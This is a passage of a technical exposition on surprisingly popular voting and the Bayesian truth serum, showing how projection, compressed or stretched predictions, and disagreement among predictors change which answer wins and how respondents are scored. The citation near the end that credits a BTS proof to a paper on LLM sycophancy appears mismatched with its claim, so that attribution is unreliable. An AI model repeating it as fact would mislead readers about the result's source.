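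In another experiment, 97 students estimated how many people agree with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". They also learned how one other person, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. The students' own answers moved their final estimates by 21 points, and the other person's by less than 10. A change of 21 points is not necessarily too much, since each answer would justify a change of 25 points if the students knew nothing else. But the two answers are equally informative, so the students cannot justify giving their own more than twice the weight of the other person's.

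Krueger and Clement had 122 students estimate what percentage of people agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test. They warned one group about the bias toward their own answers, showed another the true percentage after each estimate, and did both for a third. None of this significantly reduced the effect of the students' own answers on their estimates. Yet those answers also made the estimates informative. Across the 40 statements, estimates had a small positive correlation with actual agreement, which almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for each student's own answers.

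Dawes later accepted, citing Krueger and Clement, that people can give their own answers too much weight. But he still rejected the older test, which treats any difference between the two camps' predictions as a bias. For surprisingly popular voting, whether the predictions differ matters less than how the difference changes the vote share an answer needs to win.

### The share of the vote an answer needs

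Let q₁ be the mean share that an answer's supporters predict for it, and q₀ the mean share that everyone else predicts for it. If a fraction v of the group gives the answer, its mean predicted share is vq₁ + (1 − v)q₀. The answer wins if v is larger than that. Moving all the terms with v to one side gives:

v > q₀ / (q₀ + 1 − q₁)

The right-hand side is the answer's winning share. Under majority voting it is always 50%, but under SP it depends on the predictions. Dividing by the votes against the answer gives a form that is easier to interpret:

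v / (1 − v) > q₀ / (1 − q₁)

The left-hand side is the ratio of votes for the answer to votes against it. On the right, q₀ is the share of votes that opponents expect the answer to get, and 1 − q₁ is the share that supporters expect to go against it. On the Philadelphia question, no-voters expect 5/7 of the group to vote yes, and yes-voters expect 1/7 to vote no. Yes therefore needs more than five times as many votes as no, or more than 83% of the vote, but it gets only 67% and loses. On the Columbia question, the corresponding predictions are 1/4 and 1/2, so yes needs just over a third of the vote.

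For ideal respondents, the winning share is the share of yes votes they would have predicted before receiving their private signals. If that prediction is m, a respondent has probability m of voting yes and predicting q₁, and otherwise will vote no and predict q₀. The probability-weighted average of q₁ and q₀ must equal m, and only the winning share satisfies this condition. With ideal respondents, SP therefore picks the answer that gets more votes than they would have expected from common knowledge alone.

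Prelec and colleagues report the average predictions of each camp in their supplement. The last column below applies the formula to those averages.

| Study | Answer | Share predicted by those who gave the answer | Share predicted by those who did not | Winning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals (three groups) | True | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Trivia | True | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions | Malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
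| Art, MIT students | Above $30,000 | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals | Above $30,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |

In the art studies, the calculated winning shares of 23% and 29% are on either side of the "about 25%" that Prelec and colleagues report. Even professionals who judged a work expensive expected only 53% of their colleagues to agree, and those who judged it cheap expected 14% to disagree. In the trivia study, the winning share is close to 50%, so SP rarely differs from a majority vote. This fits its modest advantage in that study, where it made 14% fewer errors.

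These are averages over many questions, and the share of the vote an answer needs to win can be quite different on a single question. With the average predictions from the capitals studies, a statement needs 64% of the vote to win. Yes gets 67% in the model's Philadelphia question, so SP would wrongly select it. The rule got the real Philadelphia question right because respondents' predictions on it were more lopsided than average. Yes-voters expected almost everyone to agree with them, and no-voters expected most people to disagree with them.

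The averages also make projection look stronger than it is. A dermatologist who sees an obviously malignant lesion will call it malignant and expect colleagues to do the same. Across the 80 photographs, such cases widen the difference between the two groups' average predictions, even if no dermatologist projects.

### Two ways of projecting too much

Excess projection can take different forms, with different effects on the winning share. Suppose first that respondents mix the ideal prediction with their own vote, counted as 100% if they gave the answer and 0% if they did not:

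prediction = (1 − w) × ideal prediction + w × own vote

The mean of everyone's own votes is simply the vote share. Subtracting the mean prediction from the vote share therefore gives:

gap for the correct answer = (1 − w) × margin

As the weight w grows, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign, until everyone predicts that all others agree with them and the gap is zero. The same formula applies to respondents who have seen a poll, but the risk is smaller here. Mixing in one's own vote doesn't make sampling error more likely to reverse the gap's sign, because it shrinks the effect of chance variation in the vote in the same proportion as the margin.

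The result also holds if people start from a common forecast c instead of their ideal predictions. The gap is then (1 − w)(v − c), so an answer needs a vote share above c to win, for every value of w below 1. Ideal respondents in the two-coin model project in this way. On the Philadelphia question, they start from a forecast of 83% and give their own vote a weight of 1/7, which produces the predictions of 86% and 71%. People who reason like ideal respondents but give their own answers too much weight will shrink the gap that SP uses without reversing it.

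Now suppose that all respondents instead add a fixed number of points, d, to the predicted share of their own answer. Supporters of the majority answer raise its mean predicted share by vd, and opponents lower it by (1 − v)d. The net change is:

increase in the majority answer's mean predicted share = (2v − 1)d

This kind of projection favors the minority answer because more people project onto the majority answer, which raises its mean predicted share. It therefore helps SP when the majority is wrong and harms it when the majority is right. Suppose 80% vote correctly and, without projection, the mean predicted share for the correct answer is 75%, five points below its actual share. If each voter adds d points to the predicted share of their own answer, that mean rises by 0.6d points, so SP picks the wrong answer when d is more than about 8.3.

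The next table compares a weight of w = 0.2 with an addition of d = 10 points on three questions. A negative gap means SP selects the wrong answer.

| Question | Gap for the correct answer, no excess projection | With own vote mixed in | With 10 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia (67% wrong) | 14.3 points | 11.4 points | 17.6 points |
| Columbia (67% right) | 25 points | 20 points | 21.7 points |
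| 80% right, 75% predicted | 5 points | 4 points | −1 point |

Adding points moves the winning share further from 50%. For the question in the last row, suppose supporters of the correct answer predicted 77% for it and opponents predicted 67%. Adding 10 points on each side changes these predictions to 87% and 57%. This raises the winning share from 74% to 81%, just above the actual vote, so the correct answer loses. On the Columbia question, the same addition lowers the winning share from 33% to 27%, and the correct answer would still win with much stronger projection. A correct majority is at risk only if its winning share is above 50% before the addition, as happens when a popular answer is only slightly more popular than people expected.

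Krueger and Clement's experiments give a rough idea of how large d might be. After the students imagined meeting 20 participants, the two camps' estimates were 10.3 points further apart than they should have been, or about five points per camp. In the experiment with one other person's answer, students' own answers moved their estimates by 11.7 points more than the other person's did, or about six points per camp. A d of six points would raise the predicted share of an 80% majority by 3.6 points and that of a 67% majority by two. Errors of this size would overturn correct answers only when the margins were narrow. But these experiments concerned personality and willingness to wear a sign, and people may project more or less when they predict answers to factual questions.

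Surveys usually cannot show which form projection takes. The research blog Data Colada reports a case in which 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. On average, buyers thought 69% of others had bought it, and non-buyers thought 29% had. Everyone may have started from a forecast of 48% and mixed in their own behavior with a weight of 40%, or started from 49% and moved 20 points towards their own behavior. Both explanations fit the two averages, so telling them apart would require knowing what people would have predicted without projecting.

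The detergent example also shows that errors from projection can largely cancel out in the mean. Buyers' predictions were 27 points too high and non-buyers' were 13 points too low. Weighting each group by its size gives a mean prediction of 46%, only four points above the actual share.

### When the mistaken majority projects more

Yes-voters and no-voters may project to different degrees. Suppose yes-voters on the Philadelphia question predict d₁ points too many yes votes and no-voters predict d₀ points too few. These errors raise the mean predicted yes share by vd₁ and lower it by (1 − v)d₀. Projection by the mistaken yes-voters therefore helps the correct answer, while projection by the informed no-voters hurts it. Since yes-voters are two thirds of the group (v = 2/3), a one-point increase in d₁ moves the mean twice as much as a one-point increase in d₀.

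The imbalance favors SP when the informed minority expects to be outnumbered while the mistaken majority has no particular reason to expect disagreement. Prelec and colleagues found this pattern in the predictions for the Philadelphia question in the 2017 experiment. On the Columbia question, which the majority got right, the two camps' predictions were roughly symmetric.

The rule breaks down if the informed minority forgets how unusual its knowledge is. Suppose that yes-voters on the Philadelphia question still predict 6/7 yes. For no to win, the mean predicted yes share must exceed the actual share:

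2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × q₀ > 2/3

This requires q₀ to be more than 2/7, or about 29%. Ideal no-voters predict 71%, so they can underestimate the yes vote by up to 43 points before the answer changes. If they thought four in five people knew about Harrisburg, they would predict only a 20% yes vote, and SP would select Philadelphia.

Yes-voters have less room for error. If no-voters predict 71%, as they should, yes-voters have to predict more than 64%, which is 21 points below their ideal prediction. So yes-voters who become less sure that others agree with them can do more damage than no-voters who become more sure, even though the yes-voters' predictions of the vote may become more accurate.

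If both camps expect the same level of agreement with themselves, SP becomes majority voting. For instance, when yes-voters predict 70% yes and no-voters predict 70% no, each camp expects 30% of the group to disagree, and an answer needs more than 50% of the vote to win. Students in the sandwich-board study made nearly symmetric predictions. Those who agreed to wear the sign expected 38% to refuse, and those who refused expected 33% to agree. If voters made similar predictions on a factual question, one answer would need about 47% of the vote to win, and SP would almost never overturn a majority.

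The smaller the informed minority, the more the result depends on the mistaken majority's predictions. In a pilot for the trivia study, only 10% of respondents correctly judged the statement that Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. For SP to select the right answer with such a vote, the percentage of people the correct minority expects to be wrong must be more than nine times the percentage the mistaken majority expects to disagree with it. The minority can't predict more than 100%, so the majority must predict less than 11% disagreement. In the main study, people who answered "true" expected 41% to disagree on average, and those who answered "false" expected 45%. With predictions like these, SP would have failed even if the informed minority had predicted the vote perfectly, but stronger projection by the mistaken majority would have helped.

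Another problem arises if people confuse their confidence in an answer with its popularity. Among the dermatologists, the probability a respondent gave to a lesion being malignant correlated at 0.87 with the share of colleagues they expected to call it malignant. The correlation was 0.64 for the MIT capitals study that asked about confidence and 0.48 for trivia. Ideal predictions also rise with the respondent's belief in an answer, so a strong correlation alone does not indicate a mistake. In the Philadelphia model, however, no-voters give yes a probability of only 1/6 but predict that 71% will choose it.

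If respondents reported their own beliefs as predictions, yes-voters would predict 67% yes and no-voters 17%. The mean would be 50%, below the actual 67%, so surprisingly popular voting would select yes. It would also select yes on the Columbia question, because predictions that repeat people's confidence cannot be used to tell the two questions apart. Prelec and colleagues suggest that asking for predictions without first asking for confidence may help respondents avoid confusing their predictions with their own beliefs.

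## Predictions pulled towards an even split, and predictions that overstate agreement

Egocentric projection depends on the respondent's own answer, but other errors depend on how one-sided a vote people expect. Respondents who have little idea how others will answer may give predictions too close to 50%, which makes surprisingly popular voting behave more like a majority vote. Those who overestimate how much people agree may give predictions too close to 0 or 100%, which can make the method reject a majority that is right.

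### Predictions pulled towards 50%

Under a uniform pull of strength w, each respondent mixes the ideal prediction with an even split:

prediction = (1 − w) × ideal prediction + w × 1/2

Let v be an answer's vote share and p its mean predicted share without the pull. Subtracting the new mean prediction from v gives:

new gap = (1 − w)(v − p) + w(v − 1/2)

Here v − p is the gap that SP would use without the pull, and v − 1/2 is the answer's lead over an even split, which decides a majority vote. The new gap is a weighted average of the two. If SP and majority voting agree, both terms have the same sign, so no amount of pull changes the result. If they disagree, a strong enough pull makes SP select the majority answer.

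On the Philadelphia question, yes has a gap of −1/7 and a lead of 1/6. The two terms cancel when (1 − w)/7 = w/6, which gives w = 6/13, or about 46%. If the pull is any stronger, SP selects yes. On the Columbia question, yes has a gap of 1/4 and a lead of 1/6, so SP selects yes however strong the pull is.

In a large crowd with otherwise ideal predictions, SP disagrees with the majority only when the majority is wrong, so every answer that the pull changes was correct before the change. If the predictions contain other errors, the pull can help. For example, when 80% correctly vote yes but the mean prediction is 85%, SP wrongly selects no. Pulling the predictions more than 1/7 of the way towards 50% restores the right answer.

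The pull most easily defeats answers that few people vote for. Someone who would otherwise predict 0% for an answer predicts w/2 under the pull, so the mean prediction is at least w/2. An answer with a vote share of x therefore loses whenever w is more than 2x. If only 10% of a group know the correct answer, it loses whenever w is above 20%, even if everyone would otherwise have predicted 0% for it.

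The formula also covers a group in which some people predict 50:50 and the rest predict ideally. If the 50:50 predictions come equally from both camps, w is the fraction of people who make them. Otherwise, the result depends on which camp they come from. On the Philadelphia question, SP fails once more than 60% of yes-voters predict 50:50, but it would still be right if every no-voter predicted 50:50 and the yes-voters predicted ideally.

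Weaker pulls can cause wrong answers in small crowds. A pull of 30% reduces the Philadelphia margin from 14.3 points to 5. An unlimited crowd would still get the answer right, but with 30 respondents, the smaller margin would raise the risk of a wrong answer from about 3% to 26%, because chance variation in the votes could more easily reverse the result.

### The trivia study

The trivia study in Prelec and colleagues' 2017 paper is the clearest human example of predictions close to an even split. The mean predicted share was between 40% and 60% for 81% of its items, compared with 22% in the other studies. This left SP few opportunities to change the majority's answer, and Prelec and colleagues give this as the reason SP reduced errors by only 14%.

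SP overturns a majority only if people predicted a larger one. When the mean prediction is at most 60%, SP can overturn only majorities smaller than 60%. With 39 respondents, that means majorities of 20 to 23 votes.

The researchers chose the 80 statements from pilot surveys in which the majority was wrong on 39, right on 39 and tied on two. In the pilots, only 20% of respondents correctly rejected the statement that the Nile is more than twice as long as the Volga, and 30% knew that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. When 70% of a large crowd are wrong, ideal respondents predict that more than 70% will choose the wrong answer. A mean prediction of 60% or less is less than half as far above 50% as the ideal prediction.

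Uniform pull probably explains only part of this. Of the individual trivia predictions, 56% were between 40% and 60%, compared with 36% in the capitals studies, 29% among the MIT students who judged art and 19% among the art professionals. The other 44% of trivia predictions were more lopsided, and many of them must have cancelled out when averaged, since the means were near-even more often than the individual predictions were.

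The study was also the only one of the seven to use Mechanical Turk workers. They received a flat fee of $5 and took an average of 17 seconds to answer a question, rate their confidence and make a prediction. The fee probably isn't the main reason for the near-even predictions, because the MIT students who judged art also received a flat fee.

Mechanical Turk workers don't always predict an even split either. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, gave workers trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. McCoy asked workers for the three answers they expected to be most common. Of those who answered their question correctly, 88% listed the most common wrong answer among the three.

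People who have just resisted a tempting answer can easily guess that others won't. A statement about the Nile offers fewer clues to what other people believe. Questions about state capitals are more like the trick questions in this respect. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) describes responses to the statement that Seattle is the capital of Washington. Many people who knew this was false expected fewer than 10% of others to agree with them. These lopsided predictions helped SP select the minority's answer, and a uniform pull towards an even split changes them most.

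### Pulls towards other values

Forecasts can also cluster around a value other than 50%. Consensus compression means forecasting strong agreement as weaker than it is, so that forecasts span a narrower range than the real shares. With two options and a midpoint of 50%, it is the same as uniform pull. If forecasts shrink towards some other share a, the formula becomes:

new gap = (1 − w)(v − p) + w(v − a)

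At full strength, an answer then needs a vote share above a to win, instead of a majority.

Pulling predictions towards a does no harm if a lies between the vote shares in the two possible worlds. Schoenebeck and Tao show that SP is right as long as the mean prediction lies between those shares, and mixing in a value from the same range keeps the mean there at any strength up to 1. The possible yes shares on the Columbia question are 17% and 67%, so a pull towards 50% is harmless. On the Philadelphia question they are 67% and 95%, so a strong pull towards 50% takes the mean prediction out of the range. When 50% is inside the range, the majority is right in both worlds. A uniform pull towards 50% is therefore dangerous only on questions where the majority would be wrong in one of the worlds, which are the questions SP was designed for.

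Shrinking predictions towards what everybody expected beforehand is safe for the same reason. On the Philadelphia question, respondents expect an 83% yes vote before considering their own evidence. If they all stayed at 83%, the correct answer's gap would grow from 14.3 to 16.7 points. More generally, McCoy notes that SP still works when people give too much weight to the prior and too little to their own signal.

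He also found signs that people do this. He tested whether each respondent's own answers contained information about the actual votes that was missing from their predictions, and found that they did for 50% to 75% of respondents, depending on the study. However, noise in the predictions could produce the same result, because a noisy prediction also leaves out some of what a person's own answer reveals about the group.

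The closest human parallel to compression towards the middle comes from forecasts of events. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* describes earlier research in which average forecasts were too high for unlikely events and too low for near-certain ones. However, people may make different errors when they predict how others will answer.

A lean towards one answer is more dangerous than a pull towards an even split. Some respondents may assume that most people say yes to any statement. If 60% correctly vote yes, the ideal mean prediction is 55%, and predictions shrink towards 70%, SP rejects the correct majority once w exceeds a third. The same lean would help if the correct answer were no, so its effect depends on how the organizer worded the question.

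If the pull is uniform, the formula supports Prelec and colleagues' view that uninformative predictions do not compromise SP's "correct directional influence". An answer that needs less than half the votes to win under SP will need more votes after the pull, but still less than half. In the study of art professionals, "expensive" needed about 23% of the votes to win under SP. A pull of 50% would raise that share to 40%, so SP would still correct for the shared assumption that art is cheap, but less strongly.

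The argument does not cover predictions that all lean towards the same answer. On the Columbia question, yes needs a third of the vote to win under SP. If everyone predicted 15 points too many yes votes, it would need 53%. SP would then make it slightly harder for yes to win than majority voting does, when it should make it easier. Yes would still win with 67% of the vote, but it would lose on a question with the same predictions and a 52% yes vote.

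### Predictions that overstate agreement

Forecasts can err in the opposite direction by moving too far from an even split. If respondents stretch the distance from 50% by a factor of 1 + c, the prediction becomes:

prediction = 1/2 + (1 + c) × (ideal prediction − 1/2)

This is a uniform pull with a negative strength, w = −c. Substituting −c into the earlier formula gives:

new gap = (v − p) − c(p − 1/2)

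Overstated agreement can make SP reject a correct majority answer if the answer's ideal mean predicted share is above 50% but below its vote share. If 80% vote for the correct answer and the ideal mean prediction is 70%, the prediction is 10 points below the vote share and 20 points above an even split. Stretching it by c = 10/20 = 0.5 raises it to 80%, equal to the vote share. With any larger stretch, SP selects the minority's wrong answer.

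The next table compares a pull halfway to 50% with a stretch of 40% (c = 0.4).

| Question | Gap for the correct answer, no pull or stretch | Pulled halfway to 50% | Stretched by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia (67% wrong) | 14.3 points | −1.2 points | 26.7 points |
| Columbia (67% right) | 25 points | 20.8 points | 28.3 points |
| 80% right, 70% predicted | 10 points | 20 points | 2 points |
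| 80% right, 75% predicted | 5 points | 17.5 points | −5 points |

Stretching increases the predicted share of the answer that people expect to lead, so it overstates agreement with the actual leading answer only when people correctly predict which answer will lead. On the Columbia question, the majority votes yes, but respondents expect only 42% to do so. Stretching lowers that prediction further, which helps yes.

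The 40% stretch widens the margin in the Philadelphia row, but it would produce a wrong answer if Philadelphia were the capital. In that case, 95% would vote yes and the ideal mean prediction would be 85%, so a stretch of about 29% would be enough to make SP wrongly select no. The people running the vote don't know which case they are in, so they can't tell whether stretching would help.

When SP does worse than majority voting, the group's predictions might be overstating agreement. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to forecast 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections. Among the 32 respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, majority voting was right on 85 races and SP on 79. A uniform pull towards an even split could not explain this if the predictions were otherwise ideal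 and the group large, because it only removes cases where SP disagrees with the majority.

Overstated agreement could explain this result, but so could chance, because each respondent forecast 25 races and these 32 people therefore supplied only about seven votes per race. Among the 116 respondents with perfect scores on a political quiz, SP did slightly better than majority voting, predicting 91 races correctly against 87.5 (a tie counted as half).

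### More than two options

With m options, an even split gives each one a share of 1/m. The gap for any answer under a uniform pull is then:

new gap = (1 − w)(v − p) + w(v − 1/m)

As w approaches 1, the answer with the largest gap becomes the one with the most votes, the plurality answer. But with three or more options, a moderate pull may select neither the original SP answer nor the plurality answer. Consider three answers for which respondents predict 60%, 33% and 7% on average:

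| Answer | Vote share | Gap without pull | Gap with w = 0.5 | Gap with w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | −15 points | −1.7 points | 6.3 points |
| B | 35% | 2 points | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |
| C | 20% | 13 points | −0.2 points | −8.1 points |

Without a pull, C has the largest gap and wins. With a pull of w = 0.5, B wins, and with w = 0.8, A wins. If C is correct, the pull of 0.5 selects the wrong answer B, which majority voting would not have selected.

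The prediction-normalised vote, which Prelec and colleagues use for questions with several answers, has the same limit. If everyone predicts equal shares, all its ratios equal 1 and the plurality answer wins. Because the method uses ratios of predicted shares, even a weak pull towards an even split can matter when some of those shares are small. With five options, a 10% pull changes a prediction of 40% to 38% and one of 2% to 3.8%, so the ratio between them falls from 20 to 10.

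Researchers sometimes add even splits to respondents' predictions. In his trick-question experiment, McCoy took any share that a respondent had not assigned to the three listed answers and divided it equally among the other answers. This changed little, since 62% of respondents had assigned the full 100%. SP was right on all ten questions and majority voting on seven, but ten questions are too few for the difference to be significant.

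Hosseini and colleagues used even splits more in their experiment on rankings of four items, which they compared in six pairs. Some participants predicted only the most common first choice. That item appears in three of the pairs, and the researchers entered a prediction of 50% for the other three. Other participants predicted a full ranking, which covers all six pairs. SP made fewer errors with the full rankings, as one would expect if the 50% entries move those comparisons back towards majority voting.

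Researchers also have to convert each predicted ranking into a percentage for SP, and they decide how far from 50% it should be. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' examples, 40% of voters correctly rank item a above item b, and everyone predicts that most people will put b first. If the researchers enter a predicted share for a of 35% for a's supporters and 40% for the other voters, the mean prediction is 38%. This is below the actual 40%, so SP correctly ranks a first. If they enter 45% for everyone, b wins, even though the votes and predicted rankings are the same. Hosseini and colleagues chose their percentages by trying a range of values on 15 questions with known answers.

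## How prediction errors enter Bayesian truth serum scores

The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) measures surprise as the ratio of votes to predictions, whereas surprisingly popular voting uses the difference between them. An error of two percentage points therefore has little effect on a BTS score when people expect an even split, but a large effect when they expect hardly anyone to give an answer. Disagreement among predictors can also change the result, even if their errors average zero.

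### The two parts of the score

A respondent's score is the sum of an information score, which depends on the answer, and a prediction score, which depends on the forecast:

information score = log(vote share of own answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

prediction score = sum over all answers of [vote share × log(own predicted share / vote share)]

All logarithms are natural. The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm. The information score is positive if the answer is more common than this mean, and everyone who gives the same answer gets the same score. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

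An organizer can give the prediction score more or less weight. If it counts as much as the information score, the group's scores add up to zero. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, therefore describe the survey as a zero-sum contest.

The scores can also select an answer for the group. The organizer averages the scores of the people who gave each answer and chooses the answer with the highest average. On the model's Philadelphia question, where 67% vote yes and the correct answer is no, ideal respondents get these scores:

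| | Yes-voters | No-voters |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share of their answer | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of its predicted shares | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Information score | −0.19 | +0.62 |
| Prediction score | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.31 | +0.61 |

The answer "no" wins by a wide margin, mostly because of its information score. No-voters also get slightly higher prediction scores, because their forecast of a 71% yes vote is closer to the actual 67% than the yes-voters' forecast of 86%.

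If everyone instead predicted a 55% yes vote, the information scores would be +0.19 for yes and −0.30 for no. The wrong answer would win, as it would under surprisingly popular (SP) voting, and the people who knew about Harrisburg would lose money to those who didn't.

### How the score compares votes with predictions

With two answers, comparing the information scores amounts to comparing odds. Yes has the higher information score if:

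v / (1 − v) > geometric mean of the predicted odds

Here v is the vote share of yes, and a respondent's predicted odds are their predicted yes share divided by their predicted no share. On the Philadelphia question, the actual odds are 2 to 1. Yes-voters predict 6 to 1 and no-voters predict 2.5 to 1. The geometric mean across all respondents is about 4.5 to 1, which is higher than the actual odds, so yes loses.

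SP uses the ordinary mean of the predicted shares instead. In the two-coin model, both rules select the same answer, because every ideal prediction is on the correct side of the actual vote. They also agree if everyone makes the same prediction, right or wrong. They can disagree only when some predictions are above the actual vote and others below it.

Even when the two rules agree on the winner, a small shared error can greatly change the payments. If everyone lowers their prediction for an answer from 52% to 50%, its supporters gain 0.04, but if everyone lowers it from 4% to 2%, they gain 0.69. Under SP, both changes count as two percentage points.

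### Why disagreement favors rarely predicted answers

A geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the numbers are equal. Suppose that 80% of a large group vote yes. Half the respondents predict that 10% will vote no, and the other half predict 34%. The ordinary mean of the predictions is 22% for no and 78% for yes, so surprisingly popular voting selects yes, which got two percentage points more than the mean prediction.

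The geometric mean of the predictions is 18.4% for "no" and 77.1% for "yes". Both answers are more common than these means, but "no" exceeds its mean by a larger ratio, so it wins with an information score of +0.08, compared with +0.04 for "yes". If everyone had predicted 22% for "no", the scores would have been −0.10 for "no" and +0.03 for "yes". Disagreement among the predictors therefore adds 0.18 to the score for "no" and only 0.01 to the score for "yes".

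An approximation shows why the rarer answer gains more:

increase in information score ≈ variance of the predicted shares / (2 × mean predicted share²)

If predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an answer with a mean predicted share of 80% gains about 0.008. One with a mean of 20% gains about 0.125, or 16 times as much.

A larger crowd doesn't remove this effect. As the number of predictors grows, the average logarithm of their predictions becomes more precise, but it converges to a value that includes the effect of disagreement. In the example with an 80% "yes" vote, suppose the right prediction is 78% and each respondent independently adds or subtracts the same number of points with equal probability. Errors of about 11 points are enough for "no" to win in an unlimited crowd. SP would still select "yes" because these errors average zero.

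The effect can help or hurt, depending on which answer is correct. On the Philadelphia question, people predict few votes for the correct answer, so disagreement raises its score. If the popular answer is correct but only slightly more popular than predicted, disagreement can make the minority's wrong answer win.

Other kinds of error cancel in a geometric mean but not in an ordinary one. If half the respondents double the correct odds and the other half halve them, the geometric mean of the odds doesn't change. When the correct odds are 9 to 1, a 90% prediction, these respondents predict 94.7% (18 to 1) and 81.8% (4.5 to 1). The ordinary mean is 88.3%, so SP uses a prediction that is nearly two points too low. Independent errors therefore cancel in SP only if they average zero in percentage points, and in the information score only if they average zero in the logarithm of the odds.

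Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, prove that a group's average information score can't be negative and is zero only if everyone predicts the actual vote exactly. Disagreement raises the average, so it can be positive even if no one has special knowledge. When the information and prediction scores have equal weight, the prediction scores cancel this gain.

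### Predictions of 0 and 100%

One extreme prediction can determine the result. If a single respondent predicts 0% for an answer, the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer is zero. Anyone who gives the answer then gets an infinite information score, and the respondent who predicted 0% gets an infinitely negative prediction score. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) describes the lack of a lower limit on this score as a defect of BTS.

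The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces predictions of 0 and 100% with values slightly inside that range. This makes the scores finite, but the choice of limit can decide which answer wins. Suppose that 24 of 30 respondents correctly vote yes. Twenty-seven people predict a 75% yes vote, and three predict 100%. The mean prediction is 77.5%, so SP selects yes. The information scores depend on what replaces the three predictions of 0% for no:

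| Lowest prediction allowed | Score for yes | Score for no | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.04 | −0.06 | Yes |
| 1% | +0.04 | +0.10 | No |
| 0.1% | +0.04 | +0.33 | No |

The selected answer changes at a limit of about 1.8%. Few survey respondents would distinguish between 1% and 2% when predicting a vote, and someone who writes 100% may only mean "nearly everyone". An organizer using these scores should therefore choose the limit before seeing the answers and check whether other reasonable limits give the same result.

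The prediction score discourages forecasts of 100%, but clipping limits the penalty. If those forecasts are clipped to 99%, the three people who made them get a prediction score of −0.43, compared with −0.01 for those who predicted 75%. Their forecasts cost them money but still count as much as anyone else's in the geometric mean.

### Small groups

The formula above is Prelec's version for very large groups. His version for smaller groups compares respondents in pairs and leaves both members of the pair out of the vote shares and geometric means. It also adds one imaginary vote for each answer so that no vote share is zero.

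Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which this version rewards lying. Each person has had a good or bad experience of the same thing. There is a 70% chance that the thing gives 80% of people a good experience, and a 30% chance that it gives only 10% of people a good experience. Someone who had a good experience therefore puts the probability that another person had a good experience at 76.4%, while someone who had a bad experience puts it at 33.9%.

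Suppose that one respondent had a good experience and the other two answer honestly. Leaving out a pair leaves only one person's vote. If that person also reports a good experience, the imaginary votes reduce the share of good reports from 100% to two thirds. This is below the 76.4% that person predicted, so "good" looks less popular than expected. "Bad" gets the other third, which is above the predicted 23.6%, so it looks surprisingly popular even though the only real vote was for "good".

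An honest report earns this respondent −0.45 on average. Reporting a bad experience while still predicting honestly earns +0.30. In a very large group with the same beliefs, honesty would earn +0.19 and the lie −0.24.

None of these three people makes a prediction error. The imaginary votes pull the actual share, but not the predictions, towards an even split, so accurate predictions look too extreme. The effect fades as real votes outnumber imaginary ones, but the number of people needed depends on the respondents' shared beliefs, which the organizer doesn't know.

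Witkowski and Parkes propose a robust BTS that makes honesty the best strategy for any group of three or more, but only on questions with two possible answers. To score a respondent's answer, it raises a second person's prediction if the respondent said yes or lowers it if they said no, then scores the adjusted prediction against a third person's answer. The scoring rule uses squares instead of logarithms, so each total score stays between 0 and 2 even when someone predicts 0 or 100%.

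This version still relies on other people's predictions. The proof requires the second person's prediction to lie between what the respondent would predict after a yes signal and after a no signal, given the second person's own signal. In the example, if the second person had a good experience, the range is 66.4% to 79.5%. The ideal prediction of 76.4% is within this range, but an upward error of four points would put it outside and remove the guarantee.

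### Why honesty pays

BTS rewards honest answers if people expect their own answer to be more common than others predict. Weaver and Prelec explain this with a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated deductions on a tax return. People who have tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't.

Suppose someone who has exaggerated deductions thinks that 60% of people have done so, and expects those who haven't to estimate 30%. This person expects the average prediction to fall between 30% and 60%, below their own estimate. They therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, and expect to gain from answering honestly. Someone who has never exaggerated deductions expects 70% of people to say no but thinks others will predict fewer, so they also expect to gain from an honest answer.

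Two respondents with opposite answers can't both be right about the vote, but each has a reason to answer honestly before knowing the result, even if they don't expect to be in the majority. This requires both to treat their own answer as evidence about others' answers and to know that people with the opposite answer will make different predictions.

On the model's Philadelphia question, respondents average the information scores from the two possible worlds:

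| | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose honest answer is yes | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| Person whose honest answer is no | −0.14 | +0.32 |

Each person expects to score best by being honest, although the yes-voters will score −0.19 because Philadelphia isn't the capital. They think it is twice as likely to be the capital as not, and they would score +0.11 if it were.

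Weaver and Prelec doubted that real respondents would meet the model's assumptions, in part because people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions. In their first experiment, they asked 133 people whether they recognized 72 names and terms, a third of which were made up, and to predict how many others would claim to recognize them. Some participants learned that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would each receive $25. Others entered a lottery that gave them the same chance of winning $25.

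BTS can work even when predictions are noisy. Claiming to know nonexistent items lowered people's scores. Participants paid by BTS claimed to know fewer of these items than the control group did, while recognizing about as many real ones. This was true even when the researchers offered ten cents for every item a person claimed to recognize.

However, the penalty depended on people predicting more false claims than there were. If 20% of people claim to recognize an invented name and everyone predicts 30%, those who claim it score −0.41. If everyone predicts 10%, they score +0.69. Had people underestimated how many others would exaggerate, the scoring would have rewarded exaggeration.

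### When everyone makes the same prediction

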